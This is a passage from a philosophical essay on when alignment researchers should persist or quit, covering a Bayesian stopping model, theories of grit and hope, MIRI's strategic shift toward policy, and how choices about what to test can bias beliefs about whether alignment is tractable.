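| 12 | 0.029 | 0.57 | 5.7 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 0.010 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

If an answer is worth 100, she needs a credence above 0.10 to continue. Her credence is still just above that after six failures, but she stops after seven. If an answer is worth 1,000, she needs a credence above 0.01 and stops after 17 failures.

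The credences follow the same path in both cases. Two researchers who disagree about how much an answer matters can both be at 0.08 after seven years, and one should leave while the other should stay. The one who stays need not think the approach is more promising than her colleague does, because she values success enough to continue for a small chance of it. Over the whole project, the ten extra years raise the chance of success from 23.7% to 29.3%, a gain worth 5.6 to one researcher and 56 to the other. The expected cost of those years, calculated at the start of the project, is 14.6.

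### Deadlines, alternatives and other assumptions

The New Rambler's *There's Grit, and Then There's True Grit* remarks that nobody can follow a rule of never giving up except when giving up is best, and that how long to wait before quitting depends on the situation. In the model, it depends heavily on how quickly a workable approach would show results. If such an approach has a 0.05 chance of succeeding each year instead of 0.2, a failed year is weak evidence against it, because even a good approach would usually fail. The researcher then stops after 46 years instead of 17 if success has a value of 1,000, and shouldn't start if it has a value of 100.

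The model also assumes that the annual chance never changes and that a year brings either a complete answer or nothing. Real results vary more. A proof that the method cannot work should end the project at once, and a near miss may raise her credence in the approach. If she looks only one year ahead, she can stop too early, since a year's work might reveal that later years are worth much more. And if nobody could expect a result in the first five years, the lack of one by then is no evidence against the approach.

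A deadline can cut a project short. It lowers the credence that the approach will succeed in time, but it doesn't make the approach less likely to be workable. If dangerous AI will arrive in ten years, the researcher with a value of 1,000 stops after ten years instead of 17, while the one with a value of 100 still stops after seven.

Better alternatives can also end a project early. If the researcher could do other work with a net gain of 1 a year, another year on her approach would have to bring in more than 3, so she would stop after four failures instead of seven, or after 15 instead of 17. The other work doesn't change her credence in the approach.

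Alternatives matter most when the stakes are very high. Even for someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on alignment, high stakes are a reason to keep working on the problem but only a weak reason to stay with the same approach, because success through another approach would be just as valuable. With a value of 1,000,000, she would work for 48 years under the basic rule. But if a second approach takes the same resources and offers a steady 0.5% chance of success each year, she should switch once her own chance drops below that, which happens after 13 failures whatever the value of an answer.

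### Morton and Paul on grit

The researcher in the model revises her credence fully after every failure. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, argue that a committed person may reasonably respond more slowly. They think people often quit because they have lost confidence that more effort will succeed, rather than because their willpower has failed. Their example is a graduate student who leaves academia after a series of journal rejections. Persistence therefore depends partly on what they call epistemic resilience, the ability to keep one's confidence through setbacks.

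They first defend this resilience as useful, since someone who switched as soon as another good option seemed more likely to pay off would need a lot of luck to finish anything difficult. They assume, for the purposes of the article, that practical considerations can never be premises in reasoning about what to believe, and they do not infer from the usefulness of resilience that people may believe whatever helps them carry on.

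Morton and Paul appeal instead to standards of reasoning. Everyone has an "evidential threshold", meaning how compelling new evidence must be before she changes her mind. They hold that the evidence often permits more than one threshold, a view philosophers call permissivism. Epistemic aims such as accuracy come first and rule out some thresholds. Among those that remain, a person may have the one that best serves her practical goals. If persistence is valuable to her, that threshold will be fairly high once she has committed to something hard.

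For instance, a student choosing between English, physics and political science may rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has settled on physics, a single bad exam should no longer convince her that she lacks the ability. She still takes the exam seriously by changing how she studies and tracking further results, and if enough of them are bad, her confidence should drop sharply. Commitment also doesn't justify confidence in a hopeless goal. An adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and never managed it cannot become reasonably confident of a world-class running career by resolving to have one, because the evidence from her past attempts still counts.

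Under the minimal separation, c = f(E), only the evidence may determine a credence. Morton and Paul agree that morale is never a reason for a belief, but they think several versions of f may be acceptable and a person's commitments may help determine which one she uses. This is close to letting practical reasons break ties when the evidence is vague. They apply this view mainly to outright beliefs about success and do not work it out in detail for credences.

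### Whether a committed researcher needs a higher threshold

The stopping model seems to make all this unnecessary. In it, a researcher who values an answer at 1,000 persists for 17 years while accepting every piece of bad news. Morton and Paul acknowledge that someone who wants one thing far more than any alternative can rationally continue with little confidence. This describes an alignment researcher if she is right about the stakes and has no better way to address them.

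They would probably reply that most people aren't. The student could also be happy as a lawyer, and many alignment researchers have other good options. Their confidence also fluctuates. A rejected paper and a failed experiment in the same month may push it below the threshold for a few weeks, and a person who resigns during those weeks may not be able to come back, so a slower response would protect her.

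In the model, with a value of 100, if she leaves after two failures instead of seven, she forfeits an expected gain of about 5.2, counted from when she leaves. If she stays five years too long, she loses about 4.2, counted from the seventh failure. The two mistakes are about equally bad, so a slower response helps only if people are more likely to despair too early than to persist too long. Morton and Paul mention the waste overconfidence causes, but they don't establish which mistake is more common, and the answer may vary by field.

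The researcher could also delay her decision without changing her credence. She might resolve not to leave until her credence has been too low for six months, or until she has talked to two colleagues. Morton and Paul object to some such proposals. They think refusing to reconsider makes a person miss good reasons to quit, and that someone who perseveres while believing other good options are much more likely to pay off will seem obstinate even to herself. But a waiting period still lets the researcher reconsider, and she can explain it to herself because she knows her judgment is unreliable in a bad month.

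They also criticise what they call "two sets of books", in which a person believes one thing about her chances but acts on a more hopeful assumption. They compare this to treating a ladder as sound while believing that it isn't. The criticism doesn't apply to the stopping model, because the researcher who stays after seven failures acts on her real credence of 0.08.

Morton and Paul could give a more persuasive reply. The model assumes a starting credence of 0.3, but nobody's evidence about a new research agenda is that exact. If the evidence permits any credence from 0.2 to 0.4, then with a value of 100, a researcher who starts at 0.2 stops after four failures and one who starts at 0.4 stops after nine. Neither is unreasonable, and the evidence may not favour one over the other. Morton and Paul's account offers a committed person a principled way to be at the patient end of that range.

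This view has awkward consequences for a field that depends on honest estimates. Morton and Paul say that an uninvolved observer doesn't need grit and so has no reason of this kind for a high threshold. A researcher and her funder could then reasonably draw different conclusions about her prospects from the same three failed experiments. If she puts her own estimate in a grant application, the funder will be relying on a figure that her commitment has partly shaped. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the related problem of how a person's deliberation before she commits herself is supposed to fit with her deliberation afterwards. A result that would have kept her from joining an agenda may not persuade her to leave it a day after she joins, even though she has learned nothing new about the agenda.

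Morton and Paul themselves say that grit benefits only people who can withstand failure. According to a report they cite, when Princeton advisers suggested ways for students struggling in organic chemistry to avoid a bad grade, most white and Asian students dropped the course. Black students more often persisted, and as a result often got a low grade that endangered their chances of getting into medical school. People with few resources may do better to stay sensitive to signs of failure. The same could apply to a researcher who depends on a series of short grants.

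Someone with very high stakes and no better alternative can therefore update fully on the evidence and still persist, without any special threshold. Others might use the latitude that Morton and Paul describe when their evidence is vague, as long as they give funders the whole range of estimates and not only its upper end.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, is the best-documented case of an organisation that lowered its estimate of success and moved most of its effort elsewhere. It had worked on alignment since about 2003, and in 2017 it began a new, engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI then spent two years looking for better plans.

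In its January 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It gave priority to policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It continued some alignment research, although it had become more pessimistic about this work succeeding in time unless policy provided more time.

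According to the update, MIRI had become less hopeful about a timely technical solution and more hopeful about public persuasion because politicians and the public had responded to warnings about AI better than it expected. It still called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but considered all the other plans it knew of even less likely to succeed. This is the same comparison as in the stopping model with an alternative, where a person leaves one improbable project for another because the second has become the better use of a year.

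The model helps explain why MIRI kept some research going. An approach with the numbers above has a 17.7% chance of success if dangerous AI is four years away and a 28.7% chance if it is 14 years away. A policy campaign that delayed dangerous AI would therefore make alignment research more valuable, provided somebody was still doing it.

MIRI has since built up teams for communication and for technical governance, the study of how governments could monitor and restrict AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out the governance team's research agenda. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes terms for a halt that would leave current, safe AI applications available. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Exame's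 interview with Soares, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), says the book marks the point at which he gave up the technical route after a decade of work on it. In the interview, he proposes that the United States and China track advanced chips as they would fissile material. MIRI has also started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI.

It is still unclear whether the change was wise. MIRI (2025) reported more productive conversations with policymakers and said that some members of Congress had found the book valuable, but that it was not yet clear how much of this would lead to action. The new strategy needs a stopping rule as much as the old one did. Years of campaigning without movement towards an agreement would be evidence against it too.

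### Pessimists who continue

Some people share much of MIRI's pessimism but still do alignment research or want more of it. John Wentworth, for instance, agrees with MIRI that most of the field misses the central difficulty, but he wants stronger researchers to work on that difficulty. MIRI itself was supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research at the end of 2025.

They differ partly in how much they infer from past failures. A long comment on MIRI's update estimates that perhaps 10 to 20 people have ever developed original approaches to alignment, many with similar basic assumptions. The comment compares them to the physicists of the late nineteenth century, who spent decades searching for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, because they all took the idea of absolute rest for granted. Twenty failures that share a mistaken assumption are strong evidence against that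 assumption but only weak evidence against approaches that don't rely on it. In the model's terms, a researcher with a new idea shouldn't simply adopt the credence others reached after their own failures. But the comparison could mislead her, because the physicists' problem had a solution and hers may not.

People who agree about the odds can still have reason to choose differently, because their alternatives differ. After 12 failures, with a value of 1,000, another year of research has a net gain of 3.7. An organisation with well-known spokesmen that might gain 5 by campaigning should switch, but a mathematician who would campaign poorly and might gain only 1 should stay in research. Lisa Thiergart made a similar point about MIRI in a dissenting note in its update. She agreed that it could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought that over a longer period research was what it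 could do better than others.

### Sunk costs, exhaustion and lost funding

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person has spent and cannot get back. The stopping rule does not include sunk costs. After seven failed years the researcher has spent 14 whether she stays or leaves, so the loss is no reason to choose either. People often find this hard to accept, because leaving seems to make those years a waste.

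Past work can still matter through its effects. If she has built tools that cut the cost of a year from 2 to 1, then with a value of 100 she should continue until the tenth failure instead of the seventh. The skills she has gained may raise the annual chance of success. Colleagues may have made plans that depend on her, and she may owe them something as a result. To check whether to continue, she can ask whether a newcomer with the same tools, skills and obligations, who knew about the failures, would take up the project today.

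Morton and Paul discuss the opposite distortion, sour grapes, in which a person who has lost confidence in reaching a goal decides that it was never worth much. In the model, she would lower the value of an answer from 1,000 to 100 after the seventh failure, which would make it correct to leave. They also mention "sweet grapes", in which hardship makes someone value the goal more, which could keep her at work for another ten years. She may have good reasons to revise the value in either direction, but the failure of her approach is not usually one of them.

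Exhaustion can be a reason to stop for a while. Suppose that after three failures she is so tired that her annual chance of success, if the approach is workable, drops from 0.2 to 0.05. With a value of 100, the next year's expected gain is then only 0.9, too little to justify the year. But if she works through that year and fails, her credence that the approach is workable should fall only from 0.18 to about 0.17, not to 0.15 as it would after a normal year, because she would probably have failed while this tired even if it were workable. Once she has rested, the approach may again be worth her time, so a bad year caused by tiredness is not a good reason to leave permanently.

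A project can also end because the money runs out. A funder's withdrawal is some evidence about the approach if the funder studied the results and found them weak, but not if the funder simply lost their fortune. Lost funding doesn't seem to explain MIRI's change of strategy. By its own account (MIRI 2024), it had run no formal fundraiser since 2019 because of large donations in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research plans, and its spending was lowest in 2022, after it had scaled back its research. This suggests that spending fell because the strategy changed.

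The change did raise the question of money for others. A commenter on MIRI's June newsletter (2024) asked how theorists such as Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski would support themselves. A researcher who loses her job this way may have to stop while her credence in her approach is still 0.18. She should tell her colleagues why she left. Otherwise they might count her departure as another failure of the approach and abandon it.

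## What a researcher must believe, and what can motivate her instead

A researcher who follows the stopping model may work for years while expecting to fail. But some philosophers think a person must know or believe certain things before she can properly ask a question. If she had to believe that she would probably find the answer, a researcher with a 5% credence in success could not properly inquire into alignment, however good her practical reasons. So it matters whether these conditions concern the existence of an answer or the chance of finding one.

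### Knowing that an answer exists

In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle (2023) argues that a person ought to inquire into a question only if she knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. A direct answer can't reject the question, as "there was no party" does when someone asks who was at the party. By "inquire" he means "wonder", so the norm applies to a researcher's attitude and not to her experiments.

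One of Willard-Kyle's arguments starts from faulty questions such as "Why does the sun set in the east?" Friedman's weaker explanation is that asking this is wrong because people know the question has no answer. Willard-Kyle finds that incomplete, because if there were nothing wrong with wondering about a faulty question, it would be odd for discovering the fault to make it wrong.

He also imagines someone who remembers nothing about the relative sizes of the four inner planets and wonders whether Earth or Mars is the largest. The question happens to have a true answer, since Earth is the largest. But for all she knows, the largest could be Venus, so she is in no position to ask that question. She should have asked which of the four is the largest.

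Another argument comes from conversation. Jacki asks Dan why he ate all the ice cream, and he asks what makes her think he did. It would be absurd for her to reply that she doesn't know whether he ate it but would still like to know why.

The norm doesn't require a researcher to believe anything about whether anyone will find the answer. A person can know that Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died and still be sure that nobody will ever learn the number. Likewise, an alignment researcher can know that a method exists and think people have a 5% chance of finding it in time.

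The harder requirement for her is to know that a method exists. Asking how people can make a certain kind of AI system act as intended assumes that they can, and it is difficult to see how anyone could know this about systems that nobody has built. Even an optimist who thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is solvable doesn't know that it is. Taken strictly, the norm would count against nearly everyone who wonders how to align such systems.

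The planets example suggests a remedy. The researcher can widen her question to ask which method, if any, would make the system act as intended. "None" is then a direct answer, as "nobody" is to "Who is coming with me?", an example Willard-Kyle takes from the semanticists Groenendijk and Stokhof. She can know that the wider question has an answer without knowing whether alignment is solvable. A proof that no method exists would now complete her inquiry, because it would answer her question.

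Mathematicians spent centuries looking for a general formula for equations of the fifth degree, until Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no formula of the kind they wanted exists. Willard-Kyle accepts that questions with false assumptions can lead to discoveries, but he regards such questions as mistakes that people learn from. That seems harsh on the mathematicians, unless they were really asking which formula, if any, would work. He defends his norm only as a default, and says a less demanding one may apply in research or where people have little hope of knowledge. Alignment research arguably fits both descriptions.

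### Not ruling out an answer, and hoping for one

A weaker condition is that the inquirer does not believe her question is unanswerable. A question can be unanswerable because no answer exists, as with why the sun sets in the east, or because nobody could find the answer, as with how many hairs Caesar had. Believing either would make investigation pointless. The belief that people will probably not find an answer by a certain date is much weaker. An inquirer can hold it and still investigate, just as a basketball player can try to score from the halfway line while believing she will probably miss.

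The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce once thought that inquiry presupposes that every intelligible question has an answer people can discover. By about 1902 he held that logic supports only the hope that this is so. He thought inquirers need this hope, but he was explicit that it is not a belief. People who discuss a difficult question hope that there is a truth about it they can find, and that their discussion will end. He compared them to a whist player with three cards left who needs one trick, and who leads as though the other cards lay in the one arrangement that would let him win it.

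Peirce's hope is that an answer exists and that inquirers will find it, but it has no deadline. He had in mind a community of inquirers that could continue indefinitely. Someone could share his hope about alignment and still expect the answer to come a century too late, so a researcher who wants to prevent a disaster has to hope that the answer will come in time.

Three imaginary researchers show how the conditions differ. Ana knows that a method exists but thinks people probably will not find it in time. Ben doubts both that a method exists and that people would find it. Dora is certain that alignment is impossible in principle.

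| | Ana | Ben | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that a method exists | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chance that people find it in time, if it exists | 0.05 | 0.1 | – |
| Credence in success in time | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Knows that the "how" question has an answer | yes | no | no |
| Does not believe it unanswerable | yes | yes | no |
| Can hope that inquiry will settle it in time | yes | yes | no |

Ana and Ben are equally pessimistic about success, but only Ana meets Willard-Kyle's condition for the "how" question. She would still meet it if her credence in success fell to 1%. If Ben became sure that people would find any method that exists, his credence in success would rise to 50%, but he would still fail the condition. Whether researchers meet the knowledge norm therefore doesn't depend on how optimistic they are.

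Dora meets none of the conditions for the "how" question. In her view, the wider question of which method would work, if any does, has an answer. But she already believes that answer, so on Friedman's account she shouldn't be inquiring into it. Unless she reopens that question, she has reason to work on something else, such as a proof of impossibility that would convince other people, or the question of which less powerful systems people can control.

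### Whether optimism improves performance

Ana may agree that her inquiry makes sense and that the stakes justify it, yet still lack the motivation to work. The researcher in the original dilemma feared that she would quit if she admitted how low the odds were. A good reason to continue does not give her the energy to do so. If only optimism can supply that energy, a field that kept norms of inquiry separate from norms of belief would lose some of its researchers.

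This is the most serious objection to the separation, and it relies on empirical claims, one of which is that people do more or better work when they expect to succeed. *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) tested this claim by giving people false forecasts of their own performance. In one experiment, 102 people practised guessing ages from photographs. Whatever their practice scores, the experimenters told a random half that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the rest 30%. The first group then expected to get 66% right on average, and the second group 44%. Other participants learned how the experiment worked and predicted the test scores, with the chance to win a prize for accuracy.

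Tenney and colleagues did similar experiments with mathematics problems and with *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded picture for one character and can give up whenever they like.

| Measure | Encouraged group | Discouraged group | Observers' predictions for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages guessed correctly | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
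| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 | 8.14 and 6.08 |
| Minutes spent on the Waldo puzzles | 15.0 | 12.4 | 18.7 and 17.1 |

Encouragement had no statistically significant effect on any score, but it made people search about a fifth longer. The observers expected a large difference in success and only a small one in time. In another online mathematics experiment, the discouraged group did best, with 45.0% against 38.4% for the encouraged group, though the difference was no longer significant after Tenney and colleagues controlled for practice test scores.

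These results are evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one. The published figures for the first online mathematics test imply a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of encouragement, from a 5-point drop to a 7.5-point gain. The observers had expected a gain of more than 12 points. A small benefit could still matter in alignment, where one percentage point may be most of what a researcher can hope to add.

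The in-person mathematics test was Tenney and colleagues' own replication. They also cite a 1990 study in which false praise led 64 undergraduates to complete more verbal problems but did not increase the number they got right. Confident students and athletes usually do better in everyday life, but Tenney and colleagues suggest that ability often explains both the confidence and the success. They add that it would be reckless to assume that optimism never helps. They also note that early failure motivated Japanese participants in earlier research more than early success did, the reverse of the North American pattern, so encouragement may not motivate everyone.

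The finding on persistence gives the objection some support. Alignment research takes years, not 15 minutes, so a small increase in persistence might add up. But, as with grit, persisting longer helps only people who would otherwise quit too early.

The experimenters changed people's confidence only about the next task. A researcher can often be honestly confident about hers. She might give this month's experiment a 70% chance of producing a clear result and the whole agenda a 5% chance of success. If confidence about the experiment is enough to motivate her, she doesn't need to overestimate the agenda's chances. The experimenters didn't test whether such confidence would sustain someone through years of doubt about the larger project.

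### What surveys of researchers show

People can do alignment research without expecting success, since many alignment researchers are pessimists. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the opinions of about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. (AE Studio is a technology company that also works on alignment, and "EA" means effective altruism, a movement whose members took a parallel survey.) Respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and they doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

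AE Studio says in a later open letter that fewer than one in ten of the survey's respondents believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. Yet 18% of respondents said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. If both figures are right, at least 8% of respondents had such a role without believing that current methods would succeed in time. People can therefore work in the field, and even run part of it, without expecting it to succeed.

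The survey can't establish much more than that. Respondents rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale, so someone with a credence of 1% could have given the same answer as someone with a credence of 40%. The statement was about the field, and a person who thinks the field is failing may still have great faith in her own approach. AE Studio, which pursues neglected approaches, takes the result as support for them. The open letter calls the respondents "top alignment researchers", but AE Studio recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums, offering to donate $40 for each eligible response.

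People who had already left the field in despair, whom the objection is about, were also unlikely to answer the survey. About 60% of the respondents had been involved for less than two years, so their presence shows little about how long researchers persist. AE Studio's original invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, described the survey as anonymous, which makes it hard to find out what happened to particular respondents later. A better test would record researchers' credences, return to the same people after several years, and compare who had left and what the others had achieved.

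Fear of failure may also motivate some alignment researchers. Those surveyed scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions such as worry. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion and risk may help draw people to the field, though the survey didn't ask researchers directly whether fear of failure motivates them.

### Accepting a premise

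Many researchers may not need optimism, but some seem to need something in its place. Philosophers have described several attitudes that let a person act on a claim without believing it. One is acceptance, which the philosopher L. J. Cohen distinguished from belief. In his sense, believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it, while accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without feeling that it is true. People can decide what to accept in a way that they can't decide what to feel.

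Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, stressed that what a person accepts can vary with context while their beliefs stay the same. He imagines someone planning a building project who would be ruined if the money ran out halfway. When deciding whether to start, the planner takes for granted that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range. If someone offered him a prize for guessing the real cost, he would name a lower figure, even though his beliefs about the cost are the same in both cases.

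While designing experiments, an alignment researcher could accept that her agenda is workable. This commits her to working out what follows from that premise and planning her next steps accordingly, but not to relying on the premise when she advises a government or decides whether to stay for another three years. Those decisions depend on how likely the agenda is to work, so she should use her 5% estimate.

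If she relies on the premise every working day, she may forget where it came from and use it in conversations with funders without noticing. Bratman's example suggests that she can check for this by asking herself what figure she would give if someone paid her for accuracy. If the answer has risen to 40% without new results, her acceptance has turned into belief.

Acceptance may not help much with motivation, because a policy about which premises to reason from doesn't make anyone enthusiastic. But it does spare the researcher from arguing with herself about the odds every morning, which may be what makes the work exhausting for some people.

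### Endorsing a research programme

Fleisher designed his notion of endorsement for research. Endorsing a theory means being willing to assert and defend it among researchers, using it as a premise and shaping one's research around it. A researcher who endorses a theory doesn't abandon it at the first setback. She need not believe the theory, but she must think it is a live option. Marshall and Warren could have endorsed the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1980, when the evidence still favoured acid as the cause.

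Endorsement commits a person to more than acceptance does, because other people come to rely on her. If she endorses an alignment agenda, colleagues can expect her to answer objections to it and repair its weaknesses. Those expectations can also keep her working when she feels no enthusiasm. Ben could endorse an agenda because he gives it a real chance, but Dora couldn't, since she doesn't consider any agenda a live option.

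Willard-Kyle notes that research may require endorsement where ordinary inquiry requires knowledge. On that version of his norm, Ben could wonder how to align an AI system if he endorsed the claim that a method exists, and he wouldn't have to reword his question.

Advocacy can turn endorsement into belief. Someone who has defended an agenda at twenty conferences knows the arguments in its favour well and may have stopped looking for arguments against it. Her audience can also mistake her endorsement for belief. Other researchers may realise that "this approach solves the problem" is a position she is defending, but a minister will probably take it as her actual view of the odds. When she speaks to people outside research, she should state her credence along with her endorsement.

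### Hoping, and separating mood from the odds

On a common philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. A researcher who gives her work a 5% chance of success can therefore hope for it without raising her estimate. But someone in despair may want the same outcome and give it the same odds, so the account doesn't explain what a discouraged researcher lacks. The philosopher Adrienne Martin describes two cancer patients in an early drug trial who both want to be cured and know the chance is below 1%. For one of them the chance is a minor consideration, while the other says her hope keeps her going.

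According to Martin, the hopeful patient differs because she treats the odds as good enough to justify thinking about a cure, planning for it and taking comfort in it. This attitude is compatible with keeping practical reasons for research separate from evidence about its prospects, since the researcher can have practical reasons to decide that a 5% chance deserves her attention and effort.

Philip Pettit describes a stronger kind of hope, in which a person acts as if the outcome she wants had a good chance, so that she doesn't change course with each piece of bad news. This might steady a researcher after a failed experiment. It is also riskier, because she may ignore warnings or turn down better options. Even ordinary hope carries some risk, because a person who often pictures success may find it easier to imagine than failure and begin to think it more likely.

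Many people already distinguish a hopeful feeling from an inflated estimate. Tenney and colleagues found that people recommend accuracy to someone making a decision and optimism to someone carrying it out. *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?* (Miller, Park and colleagues, 2021) asked 663 American students more precise questions about what others should feel and think. The students generally recommended being and feeling optimistic, but not overestimating the chance of success. *It's the Hope That Kills You* (Miller, Park and Windschitl, 2021) found that in a pandemic, people even wanted others to make pessimistic estimates. These studies don't test whether following the recommendations works.

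Nate Soares of MIRI observes that many people seem to have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they try to keep in line with the state of the world, and that they feel guilty when they are not grim enough. He thinks this is a mistake, because a person has perhaps seven or twelve levels of grimness, far too few to represent the troubles of billions of people. Anyone who tried would be stuck at the maximum. He suggests setting the level by the work immediately ahead, raising it when a task is hard and needs concentration and lowering it when there is a chance to rest. A person can then enjoy a picnic while remaining fully resolved to prevent a catastrophe.

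This proposal doesn't require the researcher to believe anything about the odds, so it is the easiest of these to combine with an honest estimate. It may also be the hardest to follow, because people don't fully control their moods. Soares offers his advice from experience and without testing whether it works for others. A bad mood can also occasionally be useful, if it prompts someone to re-examine a plan she would otherwise have left alone.

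A researcher who takes the advice can check whether her mood is affecting her credence in success. She could write down her credence, her mood and any new evidence once a month. If her credence tends to rise in cheerful months when she has learned nothing new, her mood is probably influencing it.

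## How the choice of inquiry can distort belief about tractability

Under the minimal separation, practical reasons may affect which evidence a researcher gathers, but not how strongly that evidence supports a claim. A laboratory that needs publishable results may choose experiments that usually succeed, so its staff will see many successes. If each success makes the staff more confident about alignment, the laboratory's publishing needs will have raised their confidence, even though nobody treated those needs as evidence. Whether this happens depends on how the staff interpret the results.

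### An easy test and a hard test

Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.5 that people will solve alignment in time. She has a new training method and can run one of two tests on it. The easy test is whether the method stops a small model from flattering its users. The hard test is whether it works on a model that hides bad behaviour from evaluators. Suppose the method passes the easy test with probability 0.9 if people will solve alignment in time and 0.8 if they won't. For the hard test, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1.

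If the easy test succeeds, Bayes' rule gives her a credence of

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The other credences follow in the same way.

| Test | Chance of success | Credence after success | Credence after failure | Expected credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Her expected credence is the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. For the easy test it is 0.85 × 0.529 + 0.15 × 0.333, or 0.5, the same as her original credence. The two are equal for every test. The chance of a result, multiplied by her credence after it, is the chance that the result occurs and alignment is tractable. Adding these products over all possible results gives her original credence that alignment is tractable.

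The easy test will therefore probably make her slightly more optimistic, but there is a 15% chance that it will make her much more pessimistic, and these effects cancel out on average. As long as she updates correctly, she can't expect to become more optimistic by choosing one test over the other. If Wentworth is right that the field prefers easy questions, its members would learn little about tractability, but it wouldn't follow that they are overconfident.

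A researcher can become overconfident by treating success on an easy test as success on a hard one. Either result can be recorded as "the method worked", so if she forgets which test she ran, she may raise her credence to 0.83 instead of 0.53. If she also treats failure on the easy test as failure on the hard one, her expected credence after an easy test is 0.76. The error grows with repetition. Three independent successes on easy tests support a credence of 0.59, but treating them as successes on hard tests would put her above 0.99. Even 0.59 may be too high, because tests of similar behaviour in similar models tend to succeed or fail together.

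### Looking only for good news

A researcher who wants to be optimistic might try to choose reading that encourages her. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers a person who would love to know that his colleagues like him but, if they don't, would rather not find out. He could talk mainly to the people most likely to admire him. Derek Parfit similarly suggested that someone trying to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists.

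Salow argues that this doesn't work if the person knows what he is doing. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if it is expected, on average, to increase the evidence's support for that claim. Suppose someone picks a creationist book over a biology textbook to weaken his belief in evolution. He expects the book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, so his credence should already take them into account. The book gives him new evidence against evolution only if its facts are more impressive than he expected, and if they are less impressive, his belief in evolution should become stronger. Salow compares him to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. The case for guilt may sound compelling, but she knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, so she should wait for the defence.

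An alignment researcher who reads only a company's announcements about its own safety work is in the juror's position. She knows the company will announce its successes. A surprisingly strong result should raise her credence, and a weak one should lower it, since the company presumably had nothing better to announce.

Salow sets aside several kinds of case that matter a great deal for alignment. In one, a person exploits a known bias. If he prints the arguments for a claim in a handsome font and the arguments against it in Comic Sans, he may well end up believing the claim, but his evidence won't support it any better. Enzo's wishful thinking had a similar result. In another kind of case, a person forgets some of the evidence. After ten years, a researcher may remember that she had twenty successes but not how easy most of the tests were.

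Salow also excludes cases in which a person's own actions are evidence about the claim, as when someone's decision to smoke bears on whether he will get lung cancer. Alignment researchers are often in this situation, because their work can make alignment easier. *Accuracy, Inquiry, and Belief* distinguishes discovering truths from creating them. In its main example, a biologist finds an isolated ecosystem that will change unpredictably. She can watch it and remain uncertain about its future, or burn it to ash and have very accurate beliefs about it from then on. The norms of inquiry surely don't require her to burn it, since inquiry aims to discover what is already there.

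A company could do something similar by building only systems that are simple enough to align. That might be an excellent safety policy, and it would justify a higher credence that its systems will act as intended. But it would provide no evidence about how hard it is to align the more capable systems it chose not to build.

### Stopping when the results are welcome

Practical reasons can also affect when a researcher stops collecting evidence. As Salow notes, Kelly pointed out in 2002 that a person who wants strong evidence for a claim can keep inquiring until its support exceeds 0.9 and then stop. This doesn't bias the inquiry. Suppose the researcher starts at 0.5, her evidence arrives in small steps and would eventually settle the question, and she stops only if she reaches 0.9. Her chance of reaching it is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%. In the other 44% of cases her credence sinks towards 0,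 so her expected credence is still 0.5. Stopping early raises her chance of ending at 0.9 or higher from 50% to 56%, but she gives up the chance of becoming certain that the claim is true.

This holds only if she takes every result into account. Suppose she runs the hard test on up to five different models, stopping at the first success, and the results are related only through tractability. If she succeeds on the fifth model after four failures, her credence should be 0.32, which is lower than when she began. If she remembers only the success, her credence will be 0.83. If she always forgets her failures when a later test succeeds, the expected value of her final credence is 0.59 before she runs any tests, so she can predict that her method will make her more optimistic on average.

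People seem to wait longer for good news. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some had been told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, but people who were hoping for green waited longer before accepting the result.

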